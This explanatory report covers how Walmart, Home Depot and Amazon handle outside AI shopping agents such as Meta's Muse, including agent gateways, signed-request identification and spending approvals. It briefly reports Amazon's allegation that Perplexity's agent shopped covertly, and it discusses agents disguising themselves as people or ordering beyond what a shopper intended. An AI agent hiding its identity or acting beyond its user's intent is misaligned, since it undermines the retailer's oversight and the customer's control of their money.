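# How Walmart, Home Depot and Amazon treat outside AI shopping agents

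## What AI shopping agents are and how they reach a store

An AI shopping agent is software that searches for products, compares them and can place an order for a person. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released agents with some of these abilities in autumn 2026, and people began using them in other companies' online stores. Three large US retailers made different decisions about whether to let them in. Walmart, the supermarket and general-goods chain, created a separate way for agents it has approved to access its online store. Angie Brown, chief information officer of Home Depot, which sells tools and building materials, said in PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) that the company will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for. Amazon, the largest US online retailer, blocked other companies' agents while its own agent bought goods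 on other retailers' sites.

An outside agent is a shopping agent from a company other than the retailer whose store it uses. Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, is therefore not an outside agent on Amazon's site. Amazon's Buy for Me feature places orders on other retailers' websites for Amazon customers, which makes it an outside agent there.

### Agents and chatbots

When a shopper asks a chatbot for laundry detergent, it replies with brands, prices and perhaps some links, but the shopper still has to do the buying. An AI shopping agent can also fill the cart and pay. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) similarly distinguishes agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as searching, comparing prices and completing a purchase, from chatbots, which only answer questions.

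Some products are close to the line between chatbot and agent. In January 2026 Walmart and Google set out a plan for selling Walmart goods inside Gemini, Google's chatbot. Fortune (2026) reported that a customer could build a basket and buy it without leaving the conversation, with Walmart handling the order. Gemini would also infer from questions when someone might want to buy something, so a person asking how to get red wine out of a rug could see links to cleaning products. Fresh, frozen and marketplace items were to come later. Because the person still chooses the goods and makes the purchase, this is closer to a chatbot with a checkout than to an agent. Software that does the searching, choosing and ordering itself is still an agent, even if it asks the shopper to approve the order.

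### Buying detergent through the store's website

Suppose a shopper tells Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, to buy laundry detergent for under $20. If the store has built nothing for agents, Muse has to act as a browser agent, which reads the pages of the ordinary website and clicks as a person would. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse runs on a separate virtual machine for each user, an isolated computer in the cloud that has its own browser and stores the user's data and logins.

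To start an order, the shopper types the store password into the store's sign-in page, using the browser on that cloud computer. The password goes into secure storage, where Muse can use it without seeing it, according to Meta. The customer is trusting Meta's machine, as well as the store, to keep the password safe. The store receives a valid sign-in to a real customer's account, with nothing in the password to show that software entered it. Amazon raised this problem with Perplexity, an AI startup, in a letter of October 31, 2025. Its lawyers accused Perplexity of covertly using an agent in Amazon's store and demanded that it identify its agents (EconoTimes, *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls*, 2026). A store can still guess that software is signing in, for example from a data center's network address or the rhythm of the clicks, and block whatever it recognizes.

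Once on the store's site, Muse searches for detergent and reads the results. It can see what a signed-in customer would see, including prices, reviews, delivery dates, sponsored products and, if it opens the right page, past orders. The store can record the search terms, the products Muse opens and what goes into the cart, but it cannot read the shopper's conversation with Muse. It may never learn about the $20 limit, or that Muse checked two other stores first.

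Greg Buzek, president of the retail research firm IHL Group, makes a stronger version of this point in 虎嗅网's *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026). He says Muse can take Amazon's prices and product descriptions without Amazon necessarily learning who is shopping, what that person wants or why they chose a product. The shopper's identity is hidden mainly when an agent browses without signing in. If the agent uses the customer's account, the store can see whose order it is but still loses the reasons for the choice.

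Before Muse can pay for an order, the purchase has to pass a check by Sentinel, a separate program on the same cloud computer that must approve everything Muse does on the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can limit a permission to one task, one service, one transaction or a period of time. Meta's executives told Axios they knew that people asked to approve every small step may start approving by reflex, so Muse is meant to ask about sensitive actions, including purchases, and proceed with low-risk ones that the user has already authorized.

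Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link issues a card number that works for a single purchase (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse*). The store receives that number, and Link keeps the real card details without sharing them with Muse. A signed-in browser agent could in principle also order with a card saved in the customer's store account, since the site would show the agent the same checkout page it shows the customer. Either way, the detergent appears in the customer's order history, which may not mark it as the agent's purchase.

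In principle, this works at any store with a website and needs no agreement with the store, but it is clumsy. Walmart calls its customer-facing site slow and error-prone for automated programs, according to EconoTimes. Walmart was promoting an alternative when it said so, but the complaint is plausible because store pages are designed for people, and a redesign can move a button the agent needs.

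### Buying detergent through an interface for agents

A retailer can instead build an interface that software uses directly. Walmart did this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard created by Anthropic that lets an AI agent call another company's data and tools. The company that owns the data runs an MCP server. When an agent connects, the server sends it a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The language model inside the agent picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The server then does the work on the company's own systems and returns the result as data, so the agent doesn't have to read a page or find a button. Every MCP server uses the same format, so an agent's maker doesn't have to build a new kind of connection for each store.

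*Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (Сизов, 2026) describes Walmart's Agent Gateway as an MCP server that lets approved agents search Walmart's online stock and buy for their users. 虎嗅网 reports that agents can also fill a cart and track a delivery. The Gateway covers Walmart and Sam's Club, Walmart's membership warehouse chain.

On this route, Walmart must let the agent in before the shopper can use it to order detergent. In October 2026 the Gateway was a trial version for companies and developers, and its web page described access as limited and by invitation. Walmart therefore knows which company's software is calling. Next, the customer has to connect the agent to a Walmart account. AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), an automated digest of news reports, lists the steps as opening Muse, signing in to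 Walmart and making a request.

Who holds the password at this point depends on how Walmart built the sign-in. MCP's authorization rules follow OAuth, a widely used standard. Under OAuth, the customer types the password on the store's page, and the agent receives a digital token that the store can cancel later. If Walmart's sign-in works this way, only the customer and Walmart have the password, and Meta's machine never stores it.

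The agent sends a search for laundry detergent, perhaps with a maximum price of $20, and gets back products and prices. EconoTimes reports that agents see the same prices as people do, with offers and fees shown before the purchase. The agent does not get full access to the customer's account. Walmart says an agent may be able to find the brand of detergent a customer usually buys without access to the wider shopping history, which suggests that Walmart does the matching on its own systems.

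Walmart sees the agent, the customer and the request. It may also learn the shopper's budget directly, if the agent sends the price ceiling as an input, whereas with a browser agent it would have to infer the budget from clicks. It cannot see the conversation that led to the request or the offers the agent collected elsewhere.

The customer must approve the purchase at checkout unless they have set a spending limit in an Agent Profile, the separate entry that Walmart keeps in the customer's account for each agent. Walmart charges the card stored in that account. The agent has no access to payment-card data, according to KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, and it cannot change the payment method.

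A browser agent's maker can send it to any store until the store finds a way to stop it. An interface exists only if a retailer builds one, and the retailer decides which agents may call it, what data they get back and when to cut them off. An agent can use both routes. Muse has its own browser and also reaches Walmart through the Agent Gateway, which powers the Black Friday shopping described in PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026).

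### Retail media

Either way, the shopper may never look at the store's pages, which would affect retail media, the advertising a retailer sells on its own site and app. A detergent brand, for example, pays to appear near the top of the results when someone searches for detergent. An agent that picks a product by price and reviews could ignore the paid position, which would give the brand less reason to buy it. Walmart (2025) expected agents to respond less than people do to images meant to stir emotion, and wrote about developing advertising for agents alongside the existing kind.

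### The main outside agents in late 2026

Most of the events below center on Muse, an agent Meta launched in the United States on September 8, 2026. It was released as an iPhone and Android app, on the web at muse.ai and inside WhatsApp. By October 21 it had expanded only to Canada. Most people can use it free, and TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. Besides shopping, Muse sends email, books travel, fills in forms and keeps working on longer tasks after the user closes the app.

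CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026) reports that Muse ranked first in Apple's App Store two weeks after launch, ahead of ChatGPT. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, put US downloads at 10.2 million, and EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that only 11 other apps had passed 10 million within 40 days of launch. An estimated 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first part of October went to Muse.

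More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the Muse app as of October, according to Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*. Sensor Tower's figure of 10.2 million covers only one country and counts downloads, including those by people who never opened the app. Neither figure shows how many people kept using Muse or bought anything with it. Sensor Tower's seven-day retention figure was 30%, which on the usual definition means that about three in ten new US users were still active a week later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called shopping the top use of Muse, but that doesn't show how many orders people placed.

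OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched always-on agents called Dots in September 2026. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet on October 21. Duet works in the background across a user's connected apps and can buy things online with the user's approval.

Perplexity's Comet is older than the other three. It is a web browser with a built-in agent, so it works from the customer's own device, while Muse works from a computer in Meta's cloud. The sequence of events begins with Amazon's lawsuit over Comet.

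### Events from November 2025 to November 2026

- November 2025: Amazon sues Perplexity, alleging that Comet covertly made purchases in its store.
- January 2026: Walmart and Google announce the plan to sell Walmart goods inside Gemini.
- September 8, 2026: Meta launches Muse in the United States.
- September 2026: Amazon blocks Muse and shows its users a notice about unauthorized agents.
- September 2026: OpenAI launches Dots.
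- October 21, 2026: Walmart announces the Agent Gateway, Agent Profiles and new terms for agents in Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026).
- October 21, 2026: Anthropic releases the preview of Claude Duet.
- October 29, 2026: PYMNTS reports Home Depot's condition for agents and its talks with Meta about Muse.
- November 24, 2026: Walmart says customers can use Muse to find its Black Friday deals.
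- November 25, 2026: Herrera reports that Amazon and Meta are discussing an end to the block on Muse.

### The three positions

| Retailer | Position on outside agents | Dealings with Meta over Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Admits approved agents through the Agent Gateway | Muse shops at Walmart through the Gateway |
| Home Depot | Says it will admit agents that identify themselves and their customer | In talks, as of late October, on how Muse should identify itself |
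| Amazon | Blocks them, while Buy for Me orders from other retailers' sites | Blocked Muse in September; in talks, with no agreement, as of November 25 |

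## Walmart's case for admitting approved agents

Walmart has gone further than Home Depot or Amazon in admitting outside agents, but it keeps product search, the cart and payment on its own systems. On October 21, 2026, it announced the Agent Gateway for companies that make agents, Agent Profiles for customers who use them, and terms that agents must follow. Walmart said the tools would give customers more transparency, security, control and convenience. According to KSL, anyone with a Walmart account can use them without paying for Walmart+, the company's membership program.

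### Access to the Agent Gateway

An agent that uses the Gateway only sends requests. Walmart's computers search the stock, fill the cart and charge the customer's saved card.

For now, Walmart approves only agents whose makers it has invited. A developer can't get access just by building a well-behaved agent and passing a test. KSL names ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse as assistants the Gateway is meant to serve, and all three come from very large or very well-funded companies. Walmart will decide how soon smaller makers get in.

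Those makers have good reason to accept Walmart's conditions. Walmart (2026) reports about 270 million customers and members a week in its stores and online, across 19 countries. A shopping agent that can't order from a chain of that size is a weaker product, particularly if Amazon has blocked it too.

### Agent Profiles

When Walmart announced Agent Profiles, it expected to release them within a month. Each profile has its own list of orders, so a customer who uses both Muse and ChatGPT could see which one bought the wrong detergent. That would be hard to tell from an ordinary order history.

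Customers must approve every order by default, but they can set a spending limit instead. Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as examples. EconoTimes reports that Walmart may still ask for confirmation of an order within the limit. Customers can also cut off an agent's access or delete its profile at any time.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to each order or to the agent's total spending. EconoTimes writes of an order being within the limit, which suggests that it applies to each order separately. Sunil (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*, describes a budget that the agent can shop within, which sounds more like a running total. Under a $50 limit on each order, a faulty agent could place ten $45 orders and spend $450 without asking anyone, unless Walmart requested confirmation. A total budget of $50 would stop the agent at the second order.

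Walmart compared the arrangement to adding an authorized user to a credit card, according to The Straits Times. In both cases, the account holder lets someone else spend, can see what they bought and can remove them later. Walmart's arrangement is safer in one respect, because the agent never has the card number and can use the profile only at Walmart, while an authorized user usually carries a card that works in any shop.

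The comparison is less reassuring about mistakes, because a credit card holder generally owes the bank for whatever an authorized user buys, including things the holder didn't want. Walmart says customers can use its normal returns process if an agent does not act as intended. That should work for a wrong bottle of detergent, though the customer still has to notice the error and return it.

### What agents must do, and what they can't see

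Under Walmart's terms, agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends", according to a report by The Verge that Sunil quotes. Agents may not change the customer's payment method and may use only the information they need for the task. Walmart says it will block agents that break the rules.

Some of these rules are much easier to enforce than others. Walmart can prevent agents from changing a payment method by giving them no tool to do it. It can't check an order against what the shopper intended, because the shopper told only the agent. If someone asks Muse for unscented detergent and Muse orders a scented one, Walmart receives a normal order. It would probably learn of the problem only from a return or a complaint. This is a good reason to make customer approval the default, since only the shopper can compare the order with the request.

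Walmart's refusal to share a customer's wider shopping history protects purchases that the customer made without the agent. It does much less for purchases made through the agent, because the agent has to know what it is ordering. If its maker keeps the records, an agent that does a household's weekly shopping for a year could build up a fairly complete grocery history. Walmart's promise doesn't cover those records, so Meta's and OpenAI's own policies determine how those companies use them.

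A related worry is that if an agent sends a $20 limit with its search, a store that set prices person by person could charge that customer $19.99. Walmart has promised agents the same prices as people, and two weeks before the Gateway announcement it made a broader commitment. Compton (2026) reports in *Walmart doubles down on pledge against AI-powered personalized pricing* that Walmart will not use customer data, AI tools or digital shelf labels to decide what an individual shopper pays. If Walmart keeps to this, the $20 limit can't raise the price of a given bottle. It could still affect which bottles Walmart sends back, since the pledge doesn't cover the order of search results.

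### From ChatGPT's checkout to the Gateway

Walmart had spent more than a year trying other ways to sell through AI before it opened the Gateway, beginning with Sparky, the assistant in its app. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Sparky could answer questions about products and make suggestions. Walmart also planned to have it put together a weekly order of essentials from a customer's past shopping, place the order once the customer agreed, and plan the shopping for a party based on the theme, number of guests and budget.

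In October 2025 Walmart also agreed to sell through ChatGPT. Customers of Walmart and Sam's Club would be able to buy without leaving the conversation, using OpenAI's Instant Checkout feature. MediaPost's *Walmart Makes News With ChatGPT Partnership* reports that OpenAI had announced similar deals with the online marketplace Etsy and the e-commerce company Shopify a month earlier. Doug McMillon, then Walmart's chief executive, said online shopping had long meant a search bar and a long list of results, and that this was about to change.

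Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of AI and product design, told Wired in March 2026 that shoppers were about a third as likely to buy inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. The checkout may not explain the whole gap, because shoppers who click through may already be keener to buy, and the products may have differed too. Even so, the gap is large, and Walmart and OpenAI both acted as though the problem was real.

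Instant Checkout initially handled one item at a time, which is a bad fit for groceries because someone who needs detergent, milk and bread wants one basket and one delivery. According to Grocery Dive, OpenAI said the first version had not been as flexible as it wanted, so it would let merchants use their own checkouts and focus on helping people find products.

In March 2026 Walmart replaced the old arrangement with an app inside ChatGPT that runs on Sparky. A shopper can ask ChatGPT about products, then move into a Walmart environment within the chatbot to link a Walmart account, use its loyalty benefits and pay. Walmart regained control of the checkout while still reaching people who start their shopping in ChatGPT.

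The January 2026 plan for Gemini had already dealt with separate baskets. Products that a customer picks in the chat can be added to the customer's existing cart at Walmart or Sam's Club, according to RetailWire. The plan relies on the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google developed with Walmart, Shopify, Etsy, Target and others to connect agents to retailers' systems. A retailer can use it to show loyalty offers and personalized messages in the AI conversation, and it keeps control of its relationship with the customer.

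| Arrangement | Announced or launched | Where the shopper starts | Who runs the checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout | October 2025 | ChatGPT | OpenAI's feature, inside the chat |
| Gemini plan | January 2026 | Gemini | Purchase in the chat, with a shared Walmart cart |
| Sparky in ChatGPT | March 2026 | ChatGPT | Walmart |
| Agent Gateway | October 2026 | Any approved agent | Walmart |

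The Gateway extends the approach of the Sparky app to agents that can do the shopping themselves. It also means Walmart doesn't have to negotiate with every AI company and build a different kind of shop for each. The Instant Checkout figures are a reason to expect Walmart to keep control of the cart and the payment, whatever else it lets agents do.

### Why Walmart wants outside agents

Walmart's executives talk most about routine shopping. In the transcript of *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), an investor event, Walmart's speaker says that people buy many of the same things every week and that AI can automate those purchases. The speaker gives the example of someone who doesn't notice they are running out of laundry detergent until the next wash is due.

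Danker describes this as a more sophisticated version of the subscriptions and repeat orders that Walmart already offers. He objects to what he calls "robotic commerce", the idea that the customer has handed control to a computer. He accepts that some of these orders will not be additional sales, but thinks they are worth having if they solve a problem for the customer, Digital Commerce 360 reports.

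The rules in Agent Profiles are in some tension with autopilot. A customer who has to approve every bottle of detergent is still doing part of the chore. To get the benefit Walmart's executives describe, the customer has to switch to a spending limit and trust the agent with small purchases. Walmart's default of requiring approval is sensible for a new and unreliable technology, but it may make most early use closer to assisted shopping than to autopilot.

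Danker also expects conversations with AI to lead to purchases that shoppers would not have made using a search bar. His example is a person who has just started taking a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and weight loss, and asks an assistant what they need to know. The answer might include products the person had not thought to look for. When Walmart and Google announced the Gemini plan, John Furner, who became Walmart's chief executive in February 2026, called the shift from searching on a website or app to agent-led shopping the next great evolution in retail.

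These are arguments for AI shopping in general. Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, could reorder detergent or answer questions about a new medicine, and Walmart would not have to share the customer with Meta or OpenAI. The case for admitting outside agents also assumes that many customers will shop through another company's assistant whether or not Walmart cooperates. If that is true, Walmart loses orders by refusing those agents. But if most customers are happy with Sparky, Walmart has let outside companies come between it and its customers for little in return.

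Walmart's public statements rely on the first possibility. In a 2026 account of its AI strategy, Walmart says its goal is a "multi-agent ecosystem" in which customers still have a choice. 虎嗅网 says more bluntly that customers can shop with whichever assistant they like, and that Walmart's job is to be present when they shop.

Analysts have added their own reasons, which are inferences rather than statements by Walmart. eMarketer, a market research firm, argues that early movers such as Walmart will have an outsize advantage even if people adopt agents slowly, because a retailer benefits from appearing wherever people research products and prices. This argument seems most convincing on price, since a chain that competes on low prices has less to fear from software that compares stores, provided its prices still look good after delivery fees.

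Moving early may give Walmart experience and its customers some new habits, but the advantage may not last long if rivals also admit agents. Any large retailer can build an MCP server, and customers can connect the same agent to several stores.

David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, thinks the October tools gave people more confidence in what he called an "experimental" way to shop. He told clients that support from top managers seemed to be "making this into a real thing". That support is evidence of retailers' commitment, but little evidence of whether shoppers want to use agents.

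The rivalry with Amazon gives Walmart a more immediate reason. Within days of Amazon blocking Muse in September, Zuckerberg announced a list of retail partners that did not include Amazon (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Shopping Bot, So Zuckerberg Cut A Deal*). While the block lasts, a Muse user who wants the agent to buy detergent has to get it from another store, and Walmart sells most of the same brands. Walmart would lose much of this benefit if Amazon and Meta reached an agreement.

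Walmart has to weigh these gains against the risk to its advertising income if agents ignore sponsored products. It would also lose some unplanned purchases that people make while browsing. An agent told to buy one bottle of detergent won't look for a discount on towels unless someone instructs it to.

### Muse at Walmart

Muse became the first live agent on the Gateway on November 24, 2026, three days before Black Friday. Customers can ask it to find and compare products at Walmart and search the Black Friday deals. Launching a new system so close to Black Friday was ambitious. Americans spent $11.8 billion online that day in 2025, up 9.1% from the year before, according to Adobe figures that AiSeek cites. That total covers all retailers, not just Walmart.

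AiSeek reports that Walmart applied its October limits on personal data and purchases to the launch. The Tom's Guide article *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*, published the day after the launch, presented the service as already available.

Neither Walmart nor Meta appears to have said how many people shopped this way over the holiday weekend. The most useful figure would be the share of Muse's Walmart shoppers who bought something, because checkout inside ChatGPT did so badly on that measure. Many product searches with few orders would suggest that the Gateway has fixed the technical problems but not the underlying one. Even a good conversion rate wouldn't show how many of those customers would have bought the same things from Walmart anyway.

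### Who picks the products

The main criticism of the Gateway came a week and a half after the Muse launch, in Slobodan Manic's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (2026). Manic, who writes about how websites work for AI agents, argued that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them.

Suppose Walmart stocks 150 detergents under $20, and its server returns ten of them when Muse searches. Muse might read every review of those ten, work out the price per wash, and recommend the best one. The shopper could easily take this for the best detergent at Walmart, although a cheaper one may be among the other 140. Even an excellent agent couldn't have recommended any of those, because the server never sent them.

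A company that sells detergent through Walmart can search for "detergent" on the website and see where its product appears, but it can't easily do this with results that go directly to an agent. If its sales through Muse are low, it has no obvious way to tell whether Muse rejected its product or Walmart left it out of the results.

Walmart could fairly point out that stores have always decided what to put at eye level, and that its website also ranks products by a formula customers can't inspect. Browser agents are therefore subject to Walmart's influence too. But a person on the website can sort by price, go to the next page and see which results are labeled "sponsored". An approved agent can do the same only if the tools Walmart gives it allow it. Shoppers also have less reason to be suspicious of an agent's recommendation, because the agent is supposed to be working for them.

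Complaints about how retailers' AI selects products extend beyond the Gateway. In September 2026 the news site The American Bazaar reported accusations that Amazon's and Walmart's shopping chatbots suppressed products made in the United States. The accusations don't establish that either company did so, but they illustrate how hard these disputes are to settle while the ranking method is secret.

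Walmart does not appear to have replied publicly to Manic's article, published on December 3. Its promises on prices and privacy don't address the criticism, because a customer could pay the same price as everyone else and have their purchase history fully protected, yet still get a poor selection. Walmart could fix much of the problem by telling agents how many products matched a search, marking any paid placements and letting agents sort the full list by price. Muse could also limit the harm from a bad list at any one store by checking others before it buys, but this is less effective while Amazon, the country's largest online store, keeps it out.

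## Home Depot's case for admitting agents that identify themselves

Home Depot requires an agent to identify itself and its customer, a simpler condition than Walmart's. Angie Brown, Home Depot's chief information officer, described the condition in remarks that PYMNTS reported on October 29, 2026, when the company was still talking to Meta about how Muse could meet it.

It isn't clear whether Home Depot has added the condition to its terms of use or published a technical specification. Judging by the talks, the method was still undecided in late October, at least for Muse. Neither company appears to have announced a result by early December, so the policy is best read as a senior executive's statement of intent.

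Brown is well placed to make this case. *How Home Depot is rebuilding retailing with AI* (Kell, 2026) lists her responsibilities as technology strategy, infrastructure, cybersecurity and software development. On July 30, The Home Depot (2026) announced that its store, supply chain and contractor technology teams would move to Fran Bell, the chief technology officer. The announcement did not mention Brown, and PYMNTS still listed her as chief information officer three months later.

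The best argument for the policy is that it gives agents' makers a reason to be honest. If a store blocks every agent it recognizes, makers do better by having their agents pass for people. Home Depot offers to admit agents that identify themselves, and it could then concentrate its defenses on software that doesn't.

If Home Depot admitted agents that identify themselves, it would still need to detect the bots that keep hiding. People who use bots to test stolen cards or buy up scarce stock have no reason to identify them. *Preparing your platform for agentic commerce* (2026), a sponsored article in Retail Dive, says that marketplaces spent a decade keeping bots out, and that some bots are now among their best customers while the rest are harder to spot.

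### Proving which software is calling

Every web browser sends a line of text naming itself when it requests a page. An agent could write "Muse" there, but any other software could send the same name. Web Bot Auth, which engineers at the internet company Cloudflare proposed in 2025, adds a signature that is very hard to forge. It uses HTTP message signatures, an internet standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025.

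Suppose Meta used Web Bot Auth for Muse, and a customer asked Muse to buy a kitchen faucet from Home Depot. A single request would work like this:

1. Meta creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When Muse is about to open the faucet's page, Meta's software writes a short text containing Home Depot's web address, the current time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
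3. The software uses the private key to compute a signature for that text.
4. Muse sends the page request with some extra lines that hold the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of Meta's public key.
5. Home Depot's server fetches the public key, rebuilds the text from the request it received, and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered a part that the signature covers. The server also rejects the request if it has expired.

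If the check succeeds, Home Depot knows that someone holding Meta's private key recently signed a request to its site. It still has to decide whether to trust Meta. A fraudster can register a web address, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, which would prove only that the fraudster controls that address.

A Web Bot Auth signature must cover the site's address, but it doesn't have to cover the particular page or what the agent types into a form. A store can ask agents to sign more than this and to include a single-use number so that nobody can reuse a copied signature, but the signature still doesn't identify the customer.

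### Proving who the customer is and what they approved

The simplest way to identify the customer is to have the agent sign in to the customer's account, which Muse can already do with a stored password. Home Depot could then identify the customer from the account and the software from a signature, which would meet both parts of Brown's condition with fairly little new work.

But a password shows only that the agent has access to the account. It doesn't show that the customer wants this faucet. Google published a scheme for that problem, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It relies on signed records called mandates. When the customer is there to approve the order, the steps are roughly these:

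1. Muse picks a faucet and asks Home Depot for a cart. Home Depot signs the cart, which commits it to the product and price listed there.
2. The customer reviews the cart on a trusted screen and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The customer's device signs the approval with its own key, producing a cart mandate.
3. Home Depot checks that the mandate matches the cart it offered.
4. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the customer was present.

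If someone swaps the $140 faucet for a $240 one after the customer approves, the signature no longer matches. If the signature does match, Home Depot would have good evidence in a dispute that approval of this exact order came from the customer's device, but not that the customer read the cart carefully or that the faucet fits the valve under their sink. Home Depot also can't tell from the signature which account holder owns the device, unless the customer has already linked the device to their account.

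AP2 also lets a customer sign an intent mandate in advance, with limits such as a top price and a deadline, so that the agent can buy later without asking again. An intent mandate is weaker evidence because a computer can easily check that $140 is under $150, but it can't check whether a faucet is the "simple, modern" one the customer had in mind.

Brown's condition, as PYMNTS reports it, covers the agent's identity but not the customer's consent, so an agent could meet it and still order something its customer never wanted. Kell reports that Home Depot supports Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google designed to work with AP2, but this doesn't show that Home Depot uses AP2 or Web Bot Auth to decide which agents to admit.

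### The reasons Home Depot has given

Home Depot's executives have mostly explained why they work with AI companies, rather than why agents should identify themselves. In January 2026, Brown told CX Dive that it was critical for Home Depot to learn alongside those companies and to know what customers do and don't engage with. At a retail conference that month, she said the company was in "get out and try mode", according to CX Dive. Shoppers can now browse Home Depot's goods in ChatGPT.

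Hidden agents would make some of that learning less reliable. If Muse opens 40 faucet pages in a minute and Home Depot counts them as a person's visits, the company gets a less accurate picture of what customers like. Brown doesn't appear to have made this argument in public, but it follows naturally from what she said in January.

CX Dive also reports that Home Depot was studying how to keep its brand voice when customers reach it through chatbots, and notes that a better experience through an AI agent won't necessarily build a relationship with the customer. If Home Depot required the customer's identity, it would at least know whom it is serving.

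Jordan Broggi, who runs Home Depot's $25 billion online business, told Kell in June that the companies building AI shopping platforms had changed their priorities a couple of times and still had to work out how they wanted to go to market. Such changes are a reason to be wary of relying on any one AI company, and Walmart had just been through one with Instant Checkout. Requiring agents to identify themselves is less risky than building a special shop for one chatbot, because any agent can meet that condition and it still works if the chatbot's owner changes its plans.

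### Contractors, deliveries and returns

Other commercial reasons for the policy are inferences from Home Depot's business, which benefits more than Walmart's from knowing who the customer is.

The case is clearest for professional customers, such as builders and plumbers. Home Depot puts the professional market at about $700 billion of a $1.2 trillion total, and Kell notes that professionals tend to spend far more at Home Depot than people doing their own repairs. Contractors can get discounts on large orders, but an agent without the contractor's account may see only the ordinary price and might send the order to a competitor that looks cheaper. Home Depot would also want to know who is looking up contractor prices, since a rival could use an agent to collect them.

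Even then, identifying the account may not be enough. If a builder's employee sends an agent to order $8,000 of lumber, Home Depot can confirm that the account belongs to the builder, but that doesn't show whether the builder allows the employee to spend that much.

Many purchases are also part of a project, so a good product can still be the wrong one. Broggi told Retail Dive that customers like to ask Home Depot's assistant whether a particular faucet works with a particular valve. If Home Depot knows who the customer is, it could check the new faucet against a valve from an earlier order and warn the agent if the two are incompatible.

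Delivery is also harder when an agent places the order. Home Depot has a system, called "order intelligence" internally, that uses data from past deliveries to score the risk of a new one. According to Kell, it checks whether a property may need a gate code, or whether a narrow, winding approach calls for a 22-foot truck rather than a 36-foot one. The system can contact the customer about a likely problem. An agent may have no information about the gate, so Home Depot needs a reliable way to reach the person who does.

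The strongest of these inferred reasons may be returns. A mistaken order for a pallet of tile is more trouble than one for a bottle of detergent, because the tile may need a truck for both delivery and return. If each order identifies the agent that placed it, Home Depot can count how often each agent's orders are returned, then block the agent or ask its maker to fix the problem. If orders don't identify the agent, its mistakes look like customers changing their minds.

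These reasons apply mostly to orders and are much weaker for browsing, where the condition would reduce shoppers' privacy. Anyone can look up the price of a faucet on Home Depot's website without giving a name. Taken literally, Brown's condition would end that anonymity for people who use agents, and Home Depot could tie every price check to a named customer, including those who went on to buy elsewhere.

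A milder rule would require the agent to identify itself from the first page but name the customer only at checkout or when it asks for contractor prices. This is technically feasible, since Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, has separate labels for browsing and paying.

### Magic Apron

Home Depot also has its own AI assistant, Magic Apron, which it introduced in March 2025 to answer shoppers' questions and summarize reviews. Broggi told Kell that "the consumers loved it and the pros hated it", because it asked professionals questions that were too simple. Home Depot took the professional version offline and, as of June 2026, was still reworking it.

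Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in January that Home Depot was turning the version for ordinary shoppers into an assistant for whole projects, and testing a store version that used live stock data to direct shoppers to the right aisle and bay. By late August, Magic Apron was in all US stores, according to WSB-TV's *Home Depot's AI assistant will help you shop in store* (2026). Walk-Morris (2026), in *The Home Depot extends AI assistance in local stores*, describes the addition as localized store knowledge.

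Home Depot has a separate tool for professionals, Material List Builder AI. A contractor describes a job by voice or text, or uploads an existing list, and the tool produces a grouped list of materials and flags items that may be missing. PYMNTS's *Home Depot Expands AI Planning Tool to Lock In Pro Loyalty* (2026) reports that Home Depot began testing the tool in November 2025 and added new capabilities in December 2026.

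These tools could make outside agents less threatening to Home Depot. Muse can order a faucet, but it may not have Home Depot's data on which bay the faucet is in or whether it fits. A shopper might plan a bathroom with Magic Apron and use Muse for a routine reorder.

The threat is greater if the outside agent does the planning. PYMNTS's *Home Depot’s $43 Billion Quarter Hides a B2B Profitability Test* (2026) describes Home Depot's AI project planning as a way to influence which materials professionals choose before they order. If a contractor asks Muse to write the materials list instead, Home Depot loses much of that influence. Identification doesn't help, because the agent may already have decided what to buy and which stores to compare before it identifies itself.

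### How the policy differs from Walmart's and Amazon's

Unlike Walmart's Agent Gateway, Brown's condition doesn't require developers to be invited. A small developer could in principle sign its agent's requests, have its customers sign in, and let the agent start shopping. If Home Depot lets such agents use its ordinary website, they could also search and sort the full product range as a person can, which would avoid some of Manic's criticism of Walmart.

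Identification alone would give customers fewer protections than Walmart's Agent Profiles, which provide separate order records and default approval. A Home Depot customer might have to rely on Meta's controls to stop Muse from spending too much.

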